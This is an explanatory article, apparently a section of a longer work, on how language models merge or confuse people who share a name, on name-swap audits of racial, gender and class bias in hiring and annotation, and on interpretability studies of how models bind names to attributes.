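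A surname like Crook could be used to test whether a word's ordinary meaning affects what a model says about a person. An experimenter could invent two job applicants with identical records, name one Crook and the other Brook, and ask a model many times whether either had ever been dishonest. If the model accused Crook more often, the experimenter could replace the model's internal activity at that name with activity from a passage where "Crook" is clearly a surname. If the accusations then fell to Brook's level, that would suggest the word's ordinary meaning had caused the difference. If they didn't fall, the model might instead be drawing on text about a real person called Crook.

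## What happens when several people share a name?

Nearby words usually show which sense of "charged" a writer means, but they may not show which of two people with the same name the writer means. *AmbigDocs*, a 2024 paper by Lee, Ye and Choi, gives the example of Senator Grundy. Felix Grundy entered the US Senate in 1829 and Joseph Grundy in 1929, so "Senator Grundy voted against the bill" could refer to either.

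More context can even make the confusion worse. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models compared pairs of academic records that shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Both models confidently judged that the records in seven pairs belonged to the same person. One of those pairs belonged to two researchers named Kim who had different given names but shared co-authors.

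Training text also has no label showing which person with a given name it is about. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, had GPT-5.1 generate information about 1.6 million people, places and other things. Of these, 131,990 shared 41,275 names, so a database organised by name alone would have merged them. GPT-5.1 also wrote a short description of each one, and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, used the descriptions to tell them apart. In a sample of 100 cases where the system treated two mentions of a name as the same thing, it was right in 98. Even the smaller model can evidently tell most namesakes apart when it has descriptions of them.

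### True facts in a false biography

For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee randomly selected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and five language models wrote biographies using only those passages. The passages kept titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which could help the models tell people with the same name apart.

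Llama 2 13B described Dick Hanley as an Olympic swimmer who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer was born in 1936 but lived until 2022. The Dick Hanley who died in 1970 was an American football coach. The model combined facts about the two men into a biography that is true of neither. The Bing summary about Jeffery Battle contained the same kind of error. Citations don't solve this problem, because each sentence can have a source that supports it even when the sources are about different people.

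FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, also misses this error. A language model first splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim. A checker then looks for support for each fact anywhere in Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the check. It groups together the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about one person, then links each group to the real person it fits best. A fact now counts only if that person's own page supports it:

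D-FActScore = facts supported by the linked person's page / all facts

Suppose a chatbot writes this about Maren Oldacre, the invented court reporter: "Oldacre joined her newspaper in 2006. She has covered more than 300 trials. She won a regional press award. In 2019 she went to prison for fraud." The first three facts are true of the reporter, but the fourth is true of another woman with the same name. If the checker has pages on both women, it finds support for all four facts, and the FActScore is 100%. But a reader would think all four were about one woman, so D-FActScore puts them in one group, links the group to the reporter and finds support for only three, which gives 75%. If the chatbot had written "A different Maren Oldacre went to prison for fraud", there would be two groups, and both methods would score the text 100%.

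A score of 75% may look respectable even though the one false statement is the accusation. Both measures count a falsely reported conviction the same as a wrong date.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give the average number of people a reader would think each biography described and the average number of people whose facts it actually contained.

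| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people | Actual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote about more than one person and made that clear. Llama's texts nearly always seemed to be about one person, even when they combined details about several. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied the passages closely, but lower on D-FActScore because it mixed people up more often.

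An automatic version of D-FActScore, run on all 500 names, gave ChatGPT 95.2%, Tulu 88.5%, Vicuna 7B 87.7%, Llama 2 70B 86.4% and Llama 2 13B 86.0%. The larger Llama was barely better than the smaller one. These scores are probably too high, because the automatic version gave higher scores than the annotators did on the biographies both checked.

### Answering questions about namesakes

AmbigDocs tests the same weakness with 36,098 questions, though many are about places, schools and other things rather than people. Each question comes with documents about at least two people or things that share a name. A complete answer covers all of them and makes clear which is which, while a partial answer does this for only some. An ambiguous answer gives details about one without identifying which, and a merged answer treats several as one. The model may also give no answer.

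When asked when Senator Grundy served, Llama 2 7B said he was a senator from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Most readers would notice that error because nobody serves two terms a century apart. But if a model falsely said that a court reporter had gone to prison for fraud, they would have no such reason to doubt it.

GPT-4 did best, but it gave complete answers to only about 38% of the questions, or 58% when given two worked examples. The models did much better when given one document at a time, so the difficulty was in handling several people with the same name at once.

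A model can score low on such a test without saying anything false. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 answered 97.9% of questions correctly when it was given text about one person with the name, but only 36.0% when it was given text about several and had to give every answer. Llama 3 70B fell only from 97.8% to 83.8%. In a sample of responses that missed every answer, GPT-3.5 had nearly always declined to answer, often because several people shared the name and it needed the user to specify which one. Qwen1.5 72B seldom declined and often gave just one person's answer, which is riskier for the other people with that name.

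A model may also have information about both bearers of a name and still answer about the wrong one. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as an animal, a fruit or a person. They first checked that the models could describe both, then asked for a detail that fits only one, such as a founding year or a date of birth.

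The models chose the right meaning 85.4% of the time when it was the one they generally preferred, and 74.5% when it was not. Stating the type, as in "company Apple", raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. Even with this hint, Mixtral replied that Boeing is not a person when asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing".

Wikipedia page views helped predict these errors. The company Boeing gets more views than its founder, and when models were asked simply for Boeing's birth date, none gave a person's. Models tended to choose the person for Disney and Tesla, where the person gets more views than the company. The pattern resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact crowds out a rarer one. But the study didn't include pairs of people with the same name, who may be harder to tell apart than a company and its founder.

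### Do newer models do better?

The models in those studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat newer ones on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. A response counted as correct only if it included every correct answer and no wrong one. When given documents to draw on, Llama 3.3 70B met this standard for 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini for 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B for 41.2%. Without the documents, none of them exceeded 4.3%, because they tended to give only one answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about a name with web search off may therefore never learn that others share it.

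Chen and Zhang (2026) report more encouraging results in *When Names Cross Scripts*. They asked five models whether pairs of names from the history of the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were identical names that belonged to different people. Given only the names, the models got none of the 25 decisions on these pairs right. With a short, sourced description of each person, they got 24 right and declined to decide once.

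The zero is less alarming because declining to answer counted as wrong, even though it is the sensible response when a model has only names to go on. Given only names, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash declined between 65% and 95% of the time across 108 pairs.

Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, never declined. With both names and descriptions, it made 13 errors, each time merging two different people. It had correctly separated ten of those pairs when it saw only the descriptions, so the names seem to have misled it. Its accuracy fell from 94.4% without the names to 88.0% with them, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

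Gemini had a different weakness. When the researchers attached the wrong descriptions and told the models about the mismatch, Gemini still gave a verdict over 90% of the time and was right only about half the time. A search assistant gets no such warning when it retrieves a page about the wrong person.

Chen and Zhang also made the task easier than an ordinary search by supplying the right descriptions and asking directly whether two people were the same. When an employer searches for an applicant's name, the search program has to find pages about more than one person with that name, and the model has to recognize that they are different people. In AmbigDocs, the questions had an average of 2.9 answers, but when Lee and colleagues used a search program to find five passages for each question, an average of only 1.2 came from the set known to contain the answers.

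Some tools check for shared names. *mimeo* (2026) describes one that gathers an expert's published work from the web. It first searches for the name and, if several notable people have it, asks the user to choose. This check might not help a private person whose only namesake is notorious. None of these studies tested Copilot or Google's AI Overviews, so they can't show how often those systems merge people who share a name.

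### What a first name brings with it

Sharing only a first name with someone famous can also affect what a model writes. In *"You are grounded!"* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord gave GPT-2 XL only the word "Donald", and it assigned a 70.8% probability to "Trump" coming next. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", the probability was still 34.1%. For "Richard", the most likely continuation was the name of Richard B. Spencer, a white supremacist, though the first token of that continuation had a probability of only 2.1%.

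Whether a model links a first name to a famous person seems to depend heavily on its training text. Given only the first names of a list of people in the news, GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, produced the famous surname for 50.7% of them. The original GPT, which was trained on fiction, did so for none.

The researchers then had the models complete sentences such as "Donald is a" 50 times for each name. GPT-2 XL's continuations for "Donald" had an average negativity score of 0.546 out of 1, compared with 0.331 across all names. Fame alone cannot explain the high scores, because "Alice" scored higher, at 0.620.

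Shwartz and colleagues also tested whether changing the names in a text affected models' answers. They wrote 26 short passages and questions with slots for two names, then swapped the names. One version of the RoBERTa model changed its answer 9.8% of the time on average, and 34.6% of the time when one of the names was Hillary. Models trained on a different task, which used names more generically, were much less affected. The researchers worry that a program screening CVs could reject an applicant called Donald because of associations with that name.

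These models are far older than today's chatbots. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a more recent method that uses the link deliberately. The method prompts a model to recall famous people with the same or a similar name, then uses their nationalities to guess where a stranger comes from. This relies on models being able to make the connection when asked, but it doesn't show whether a famous Donald influences what a current chatbot writes about an unknown one.

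### Does the better-documented person win?

Evidence suggests that when several people share a name, models often favour the better-documented person. Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers and supplied one document for the first answer and between one and three for the second. As the imbalance grew, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by up to 8%, which the researchers attribute to the model favouring the answer with more documents and leaving out the other. Models also seem to favour famous people when they guess. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that in multiple-choice tests where "none of the above" was correct, models chose that option 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

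Chiang and Lee's results, however, suggest that models have little preference for the more famous person. When the retrieved passages covered several people but a model wrote about only one, it chose the person with the most Wikipedia page views in 45% to 55% of cases. With two people, choosing at random would give 50%. Fame may therefore matter less when a model is given text about both people, and more when it relies on stored knowledge or when the search results mostly cover one of them.

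A private person who shares a name with a notorious one is likely to be at a disadvantage, because the model may have learned almost nothing about them in training and most of the search results may be about the other person. Lee and colleagues suggest that when a name is much more likely to refer to one person than to anyone else, answering about that person can be more useful than not answering. This makes sense for most questions about Michael Jordan. But suppose that 95 of every 100 people who ask about Maren Oldacre mean a notorious fraudster. If a chatbot always describes the fraudster, an employer who asks about the reporter will get a description of the wrong person.

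The employer could add a detail, such as the reporter's town or newspaper, which a search could match to the reporter's hundreds of bylines. A nurse with the same name might appear on a single staff page, or nowhere, so the model might attach the detail from the employer's question to the fraudster's conviction. The tests described here can't show how often that happens, because they mostly used names with Wikipedia pages. The nurse could also lose the job over an accurate answer about the fraudster, if it doesn't make clear which Maren Oldacre it describes.

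## What changes when only the name is changed?

A chatbot can harm a nurse called Maren Oldacre by confusing her with a fraudster of the same name. But a name can also count against someone who has no notorious namesake, because it suggests a race or social class. Researchers test for this with a name-swap audit, which changes only the name in an input and compares the outputs.

The method is older than language models. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés under typically White or typically Black names. Employers called back applicants with White names 50% more often, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched the web for people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an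 arrest record appeared more often beside typically Black names, whether or not the advertiser had a record for the name. She could not tell whether the advertiser's choices, people's clicks or Google's software had caused the difference.

### How the comparison works

Gao and colleagues adapted the résumé experiment to 14 language models. For thousands of real job postings, they invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. One had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to inviting each candidate to a phone interview. Usually both candidates got the same answer, so the gap comes from the pairs that the model split:

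gap = (pairs where only the White name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a result as uneven as 953 to 443 would almost never happen by chance.

An audit also needs many names. Someone who compares only Emily with Lakisha can't tell whether a model is responding to race or to something specific to one of those names, such as a famous bearer. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a hiring audit, used at least 670 full names for each group and put each on at most 12 résumés. An audit can also use other edits as a control. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), which audits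 a search model, also replaces "Emily" with invented words such as "Zephyrox", and replaces "dedicated" with "committed", to check whether any small edit changes the results as much as a change of name does.

Testing many models or traits makes false alarms more likely. With 14 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. When Gao and colleagues did this, the racial gaps in two of the 14 models were no longer significant.

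Comparing several groups at once can also mislead. A model may give slightly different scores when someone repeats the same question. If this noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two scores differ by 1.13 on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.53. So a researcher who divides the spread across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs will get a ratio of about 2.25 even if names have no effect. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *AgentFairBench* after an earlier draft of the paper had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

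### Crime, character and trust

The tests in which GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" come from a 2021 study by Abubakar Abid and colleagues, who changed the name of a religious group instead of a person's name. According to *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026), GPT-3 continued "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent in about 66% of trials, far more than for any other religion tested.

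In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues used a matched-guise test, which presents the same content in two dialects. They gave language models statements in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English of a crime and to sentence them to death.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) used both methods on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He put 200 first names into 211 short self-introductions. In one, the person says they enjoy quiet moments at home and that routine suits them. The models judged whether each of 39 descriptions was more likely than not to be true of the person. The descriptions covered aggression, trustworthiness, drug use and prison, as well as more ordinary traits.

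Black names raised the share of "yes" answers for "aggressive" by 1.2 percentage points on average compared with White names. The gap went in the same direction in 18 of the 19 models, but it was statistically significant in only one. For prison and drug use, the gaps averaged only 0.2 points each, and most models didn't show them. Arab names made the models slightly less likely to call someone angry, contrary to the stereotype.

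Agreement among the 18 models is weaker evidence than it looks. They were all tested on the same 40 names for each group and probably trained on much of the same text, so a few unusual names could have shifted all their results in the same direction. But the yes-or-no format could also hide a real effect. A model that assigned one person a 2% chance of having been in prison and another a 20% chance would answer "no" for both.

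Changing the dialect had a much larger effect than changing the name. The table shows the average change in "yes" answers, in percentage points, when a Black name replaced a White one and when African American English replaced Standard American English.

| Description | Change of name | Change of dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
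| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The last two rows partly concern wording, which the dialect test changes. That doesn't explain the results for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that Törnberg describes as an extreme case. It linked none of the Standard American English texts to prison, but 22% of the African American English texts. For drug use, the figures were 0.4% and 26.9%. These attributions are plainly stigmatising, although they rest on only 15 pairs of texts.

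*FairFund-Bench* (2026) tests how models allocate charitable aid to people whose appeals carry different names. The models rated minority claimants higher when reading appeals one at a time, but ranked some of them lower when comparing appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction.

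This null result rules out only effects large enough for the test to detect. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a bias of 0.50 in the triage data, their analysis recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably detect planted biases of 0.10 or less. An extended test did rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest one in the aid study, 0.067 of a position, but a penalty of that size could have gone unnoticed in lending and triage.

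When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names, side by side, the models always ranked the four equally, and in 89% of cases their responses described the request as a fairness or bias test. The ties may just mean that the applications were the same, rather than indicate a hidden preference, because the models also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed. The researchers therefore relied on a disguised version, in which the applications also differed in quality. In that version, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 of a position, as much as any demographic difference they measured.

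### Hiring, where the direction keeps changing

There are far more audits of hiring, and they disagree about who benefits. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random instead of using matched pairs, because in a sample that large each group should have similar qualifications on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower.

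Such small gaps can matter because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.3 could mean that about one résumé in 16 lost five points. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men's chance of passing was 1.4 percentage points lower than White men's, and Black women's was 1.7 points higher. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covers five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers' summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five favoured women. It is inconsistent about Black men, with one passage reporting lower scores in most of the models and another in all five.

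Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap differed between older and newer models. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of their 14 models to favour White names significantly. The others, released in 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues think that later training to make models behave well first reversed the bias and then reduced it. Törnberg also suspects overcorrection, because the models he tested favoured minority names for hiring but marked down African American English, and names are easy to audit. Neither study compared the same model before and after such training, so the explanation remains an inference.

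The same model can appear biased in opposite directions. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men by 1.92 points. The two teams used different résumés, and An's team asked for a score while Gao's asked for a yes or no. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate, and GPT-3.5 and four other models all gave men more, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. However, their male and female résumés differed in more than the name. They also had different pronouns and descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers made the descriptions identical on 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

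Results again differ in some of the smaller recent audits. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, Morla and colleagues found a slight effect in hiring, with White men's names scoring lowest. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which includes surnames associated with Indian castes, reports little or no average bias when models matched candidates to a clear job description. The same models favoured some castes when asked to invent names for people in various occupations, so they had the associations but didn't seem to use them when given a job description.

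### Do associations predict decisions?

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated among wealthy families in Santiago. He chose ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. He included the rare names to check whether a model was responding to high status or just to an unusual name.

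To measure association, he had eight models divide 100 probability points among possible universities or types of secondary school for someone with a given surname. The score was the average number of points given to the high-status options. A second version let the models decline to guess.

To measure decisions, he wrote 192 profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the models scored it with an elite surname, a common surname and no surname. Each model answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses. The table shows how much higher elite surnames scored than common ones. The decision gaps are in standard deviations, so models that use the scoring scale differently can be compared.

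| Model | Association gap, in points | Decision gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 |

Rarity does not explain the associations, because all eight models also gave elite surnames more points than rare ones. Yet changing the surname hardly affected the models' decisions. In five models, the results ruled out a difference larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, the limit that Abdullah X had set in advance. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to rule out a difference of that size. Only Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations, showed a decision gap that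 was significant before correction for multiple tests.

The correlation between the two gaps was 0.201 across the eight models, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Abdullah X also matched each elite surname with a common one and found a correlation of only 0.065 across the 80 combinations of pair and model. But nearly all the decision gaps were close to zero, so there was little variation for the associations to predict. Gemini and Claude strongly linked these surnames with status and still scored the applicants almost identically, which is more informative than either correlation.

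The models also differed in whether they stated the association when they could decline to guess. Gemini still inferred a background for every elite surname and for none of the others. GPT-5.4 Mini declined every time, although it showed an association gap of 40.80 points when it had to answer. A tester who used only the version that allowed declining would have missed GPT-5.4 Mini's association.

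The decision tasks gave the models little reason to rely on surnames, because the profiles contained relevant evidence and the main prompts specified how to weigh it. There was also no significant gap after correction when the prompts omitted the weights, but the models still had the evidence. An employer who asks a chatbot whether a stranger is honest may give it only a name. The study also concerned social class, not crime, and nobody has shown that the result applies to accusations. Abdullah X had planned to repeat some runs and try the prompts in English, but he cancelled this because the project had cost $7.10, which was over his $6.75 limit for going ahead.

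Bai and colleagues did find a correlation between GPT-4's word associations and its decisions, but their decision tasks mirrored their word lists. In some software, embedding associations are part of the decision itself. In 2024, University of Washington researchers tested three models that rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to that of a job description. The models favoured White names 85% of the time and never preferred a Black man's name to a White man's.

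### What else a name carries

Names that signal different races usually differ in other ways too. When Morla and colleagues asked models what their test names suggested, the answers matched the intended race almost perfectly, but the models' guesses about social class also varied with race. Age and nationality can also vary. Törnberg's list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest someone elderly, and his list of Arab men's names includes Rajesh, which is Indian, and Alain, which is French.

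Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate some of these influences. They gave five small models sentences with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted better, collecting 300,000 answers. The order of the options had the biggest influence, with the odds of choosing the name listed first between 2.5 and 22 times those of choosing the other. Gender came next, followed by age, popularity and race. The paper concludes that all the models lean towards White names, but its estimates for race point the other way in two of the five. The models chose female names more often for the sentence about someone who "recently got in a fight with a spouse" than for the average sentence.

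A name's popularity matters partly because it affects how a model splits the name into tokens. "Emily" may be a single token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter records through 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all of them. Among fairly common names, 64.8% of those typical of White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those typical of Black women. Racial and gender differences remained after they accounted for the names' frequency and length.

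An audit that swaps a White man's name for a Black woman's will therefore often swap one token for several. To see whether this matters, Nayeem and Rafiei paired 200 single-token names with similar names that split into two or three pieces. Both names in a pair were typical of the same race and gender, and about equally common and long. The researchers put them into prompts about fellowships, jobs, medical care and loans, then read the model's probabilities for relevant adjectives at a middle layer:

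score = sum of (probability of each adjective × its weight)

For fellowships, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00 and "lacking" had a weight of −3.13. On average across three models, single-token names scored 0.131 higher than multi-token names, equivalent to moving 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent". For loans, where the adjectives described trustworthiness, the gap was 0.051, though one of the three models scored single-token names lower.

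These differences are small, and not all of them lasted. By the model's final layer, the fellowship gap had shrunk and the gaps for jobs and medical care had reversed. When Nayeem and Rafiei shifted the names' internal activity along the measured directions, the model's later choices changed. This shows that the directions can affect a decision, but not that tokenization normally makes them do so. The researchers don't claim to have isolated tokenization as the cause, because they couldn't see how often each name appeared in the training text or which words appeared near it.

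Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a name did not noticeably affect which names their models chose. The two results may be compatible, because they took most of their names from lists of the 500 most popular, which probably include few that split into many pieces, and they looked at final choices instead of activity partway through the model.

### Which association did it?

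A well-run name swap shows that the name caused the difference in output, for the model and prompt tested, but not which of the name's associations was responsible. For example, *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) tests how the names of Chicago neighbourhoods affect seven models' safety ratings. In all seven, the names lowered the ratings more where a larger share of residents was Black. But once the researchers accounted for recorded crime, the share of Black residents had no detectable effect of its own in any model except GPT-4o.

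Someone who only swapped the names would have seen a racial pattern in every model and might have concluded that the models were responding to race. But recorded crime isn't a neutral alternative, because records of offences such as drug possession depend partly on where the police look. The researchers therefore compared different kinds of crime, including homicide, for which police activity distorts the records much less. GPT-4o-mini still rated parts of Chicago's South and West Sides as less safe than their homicide rates would predict.

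If a model gives a job applicant called Jamal a lower score because of his name, that is unfair whether the model associates the name with race or with poverty. But the difference matters to whoever has to fix the model, since removing what it has learned about race might still leave the name linked to a lower score through class. Changing only the name can't show which association caused the lower score, and it has the same limit when testing a false accusation. If a chatbot calls Maren Oldacre a fraudster but doesn't say this about an invented name in the same question, her name caused the accusation. The swap can't show whether the accusation came from her own bylines or from another woman's conviction.

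## How does a model keep track of who did what in a text?

A chatbot can accuse the wrong person even when it is given an accurate text in which no two people share a name. For example, a court report might read, "Berger reported on the trial, Weiss was convicted of fraud, Lang testified." All three surnames appear close to "fraud", but the model has to bind the conviction only to Weiss. If Copilot misread Martin Bernklau's articles while answering a question about him, it probably failed at this binding.

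The model has to create this link in its internal activity as it reads, because it has never seen the sentence before and so can't have stored the link in its weights. Researchers therefore look for the link in that activity.

### Changing the activity and leaving the text alone

Their main tool is activation patching. On the court report, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on the report and save its internal activity at every token.
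2. Run it on a second version, in which Weiss's offence is arson, and save that activity too.
3. Return to the first version and replace the activity at "fraud" with the activity saved at "arson". Keep everything else as it was.
4. Ask what Weiss was convicted of.

If the model now answers "arson", although the text still reads "fraud", the model is getting the offence from the activity at that one word. If the answer stays the same, the model must be getting the offence from somewhere else.

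Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used this method on short passages that say Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city one of them lives in. They mainly used a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. When they replaced the model's internal activity for one country with its activity for another, the model changed its answer for the person paired with the replaced country and kept its answer for the other person. When they altered the apparent positions of the two names, the answers hardly changed.

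They concluded that the model gives each name and its attribute a matching pair of tags, which they call binding IDs. The tags are lists of numbers that the model adds to its representation of each word. In the court report, Weiss is the second person, so the activity would be roughly

activity at "Weiss" = representation of Weiss + name tag 2

activity at "fraud" = representation of fraud + attribute tag 2

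To answer a question about Weiss, the model finds the attribute whose tag matches his.

Nobody can read a tag directly, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activity at the second name over 500 samples and subtracted the average at the first name. The particular names average out, which leaves the difference between the tags. They could then swap the two people's tags, without changing who the people were, by adding this difference at one name and subtracting it at the other. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the text.

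| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between the countries and between the names | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the tags on one side made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping them on both sides made the pairs match again, which restored the correct answers. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the tags. If the court report works the same way, swapping the tags of Berger and Weiss would make the model name Berger as the fraudster, even though the text is unchanged.

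Tags can cause errors even when they aren't wrong. When the researchers moved two people's tags close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The percentages in the table are also corrected for the model's tendency to favour whichever country comes later in the text, but the answers a chatbot gives its users are not.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and exchanging these tags worked better in larger models. The tags could also separate people with the same first name. In one test, a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan had different hobbies, and the model distinguished them almost perfectly when the question included the country. But the mechanism isn't universal, since another model doing a multiple-choice task stored the label and its option together in one place instead of giving them matching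 tags.

### Three ways to find the answer

Most of those passages had only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer:

- **By position.** The model works out that the question concerns, say, the second clause, and takes the answer from there.
- **By the queried word.** The model looks for the answer that it has linked to a word in the question. The researchers call this the lexical mechanism.
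- **By a direct pointer.** The model follows a pointer that leads straight to the answer word. The researchers call this the reflexive mechanism.

Position can help with any question about the court report, but which of the other two can help depends on word order. A model of this type passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. "Weiss" comes before "fraud", so the activity at "fraud" can record that this offence goes with Weiss. To answer "What was Weiss convicted of?", the model can use the name in the question to find the offence linked to it.

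"Who was convicted of fraud?" is harder because the model processed "Weiss" before it read "fraud", so the activity at "Weiss" can't contain the offence. Instead, the model needs the pointer to "Weiss" that it copied into the activity at "fraud" while reading. When "fraud" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and uses it to find the name. In a headline such as "Fraud conviction for Weiss", the name comes last, so the model could use the queried word to answer the same question.

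To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the model's activity at the end of the second question into the same point in the first. If the model was using position, it should now answer "jam", because Ann is in the second clause of the second text and jam is in the second clause of the first. If it was using the queried word, it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. If it was using the pointer, it should answer "pie", which is what Ann loves in the second text. An answer of "tea" would mean that the copying had no effect.

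With 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many of the model's other answers came from clauses close to the expected one, so position still roughly indicated where the answer came from. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, though only two were tested on all ten tasks and the other seven on two each.

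The researchers then combined the mechanisms in one formula, which gives every clause a score:

score = position weight × closeness to the expected position + queried-word weight, if that word leads to this clause + pointer weight, if the pointer leads to this clause

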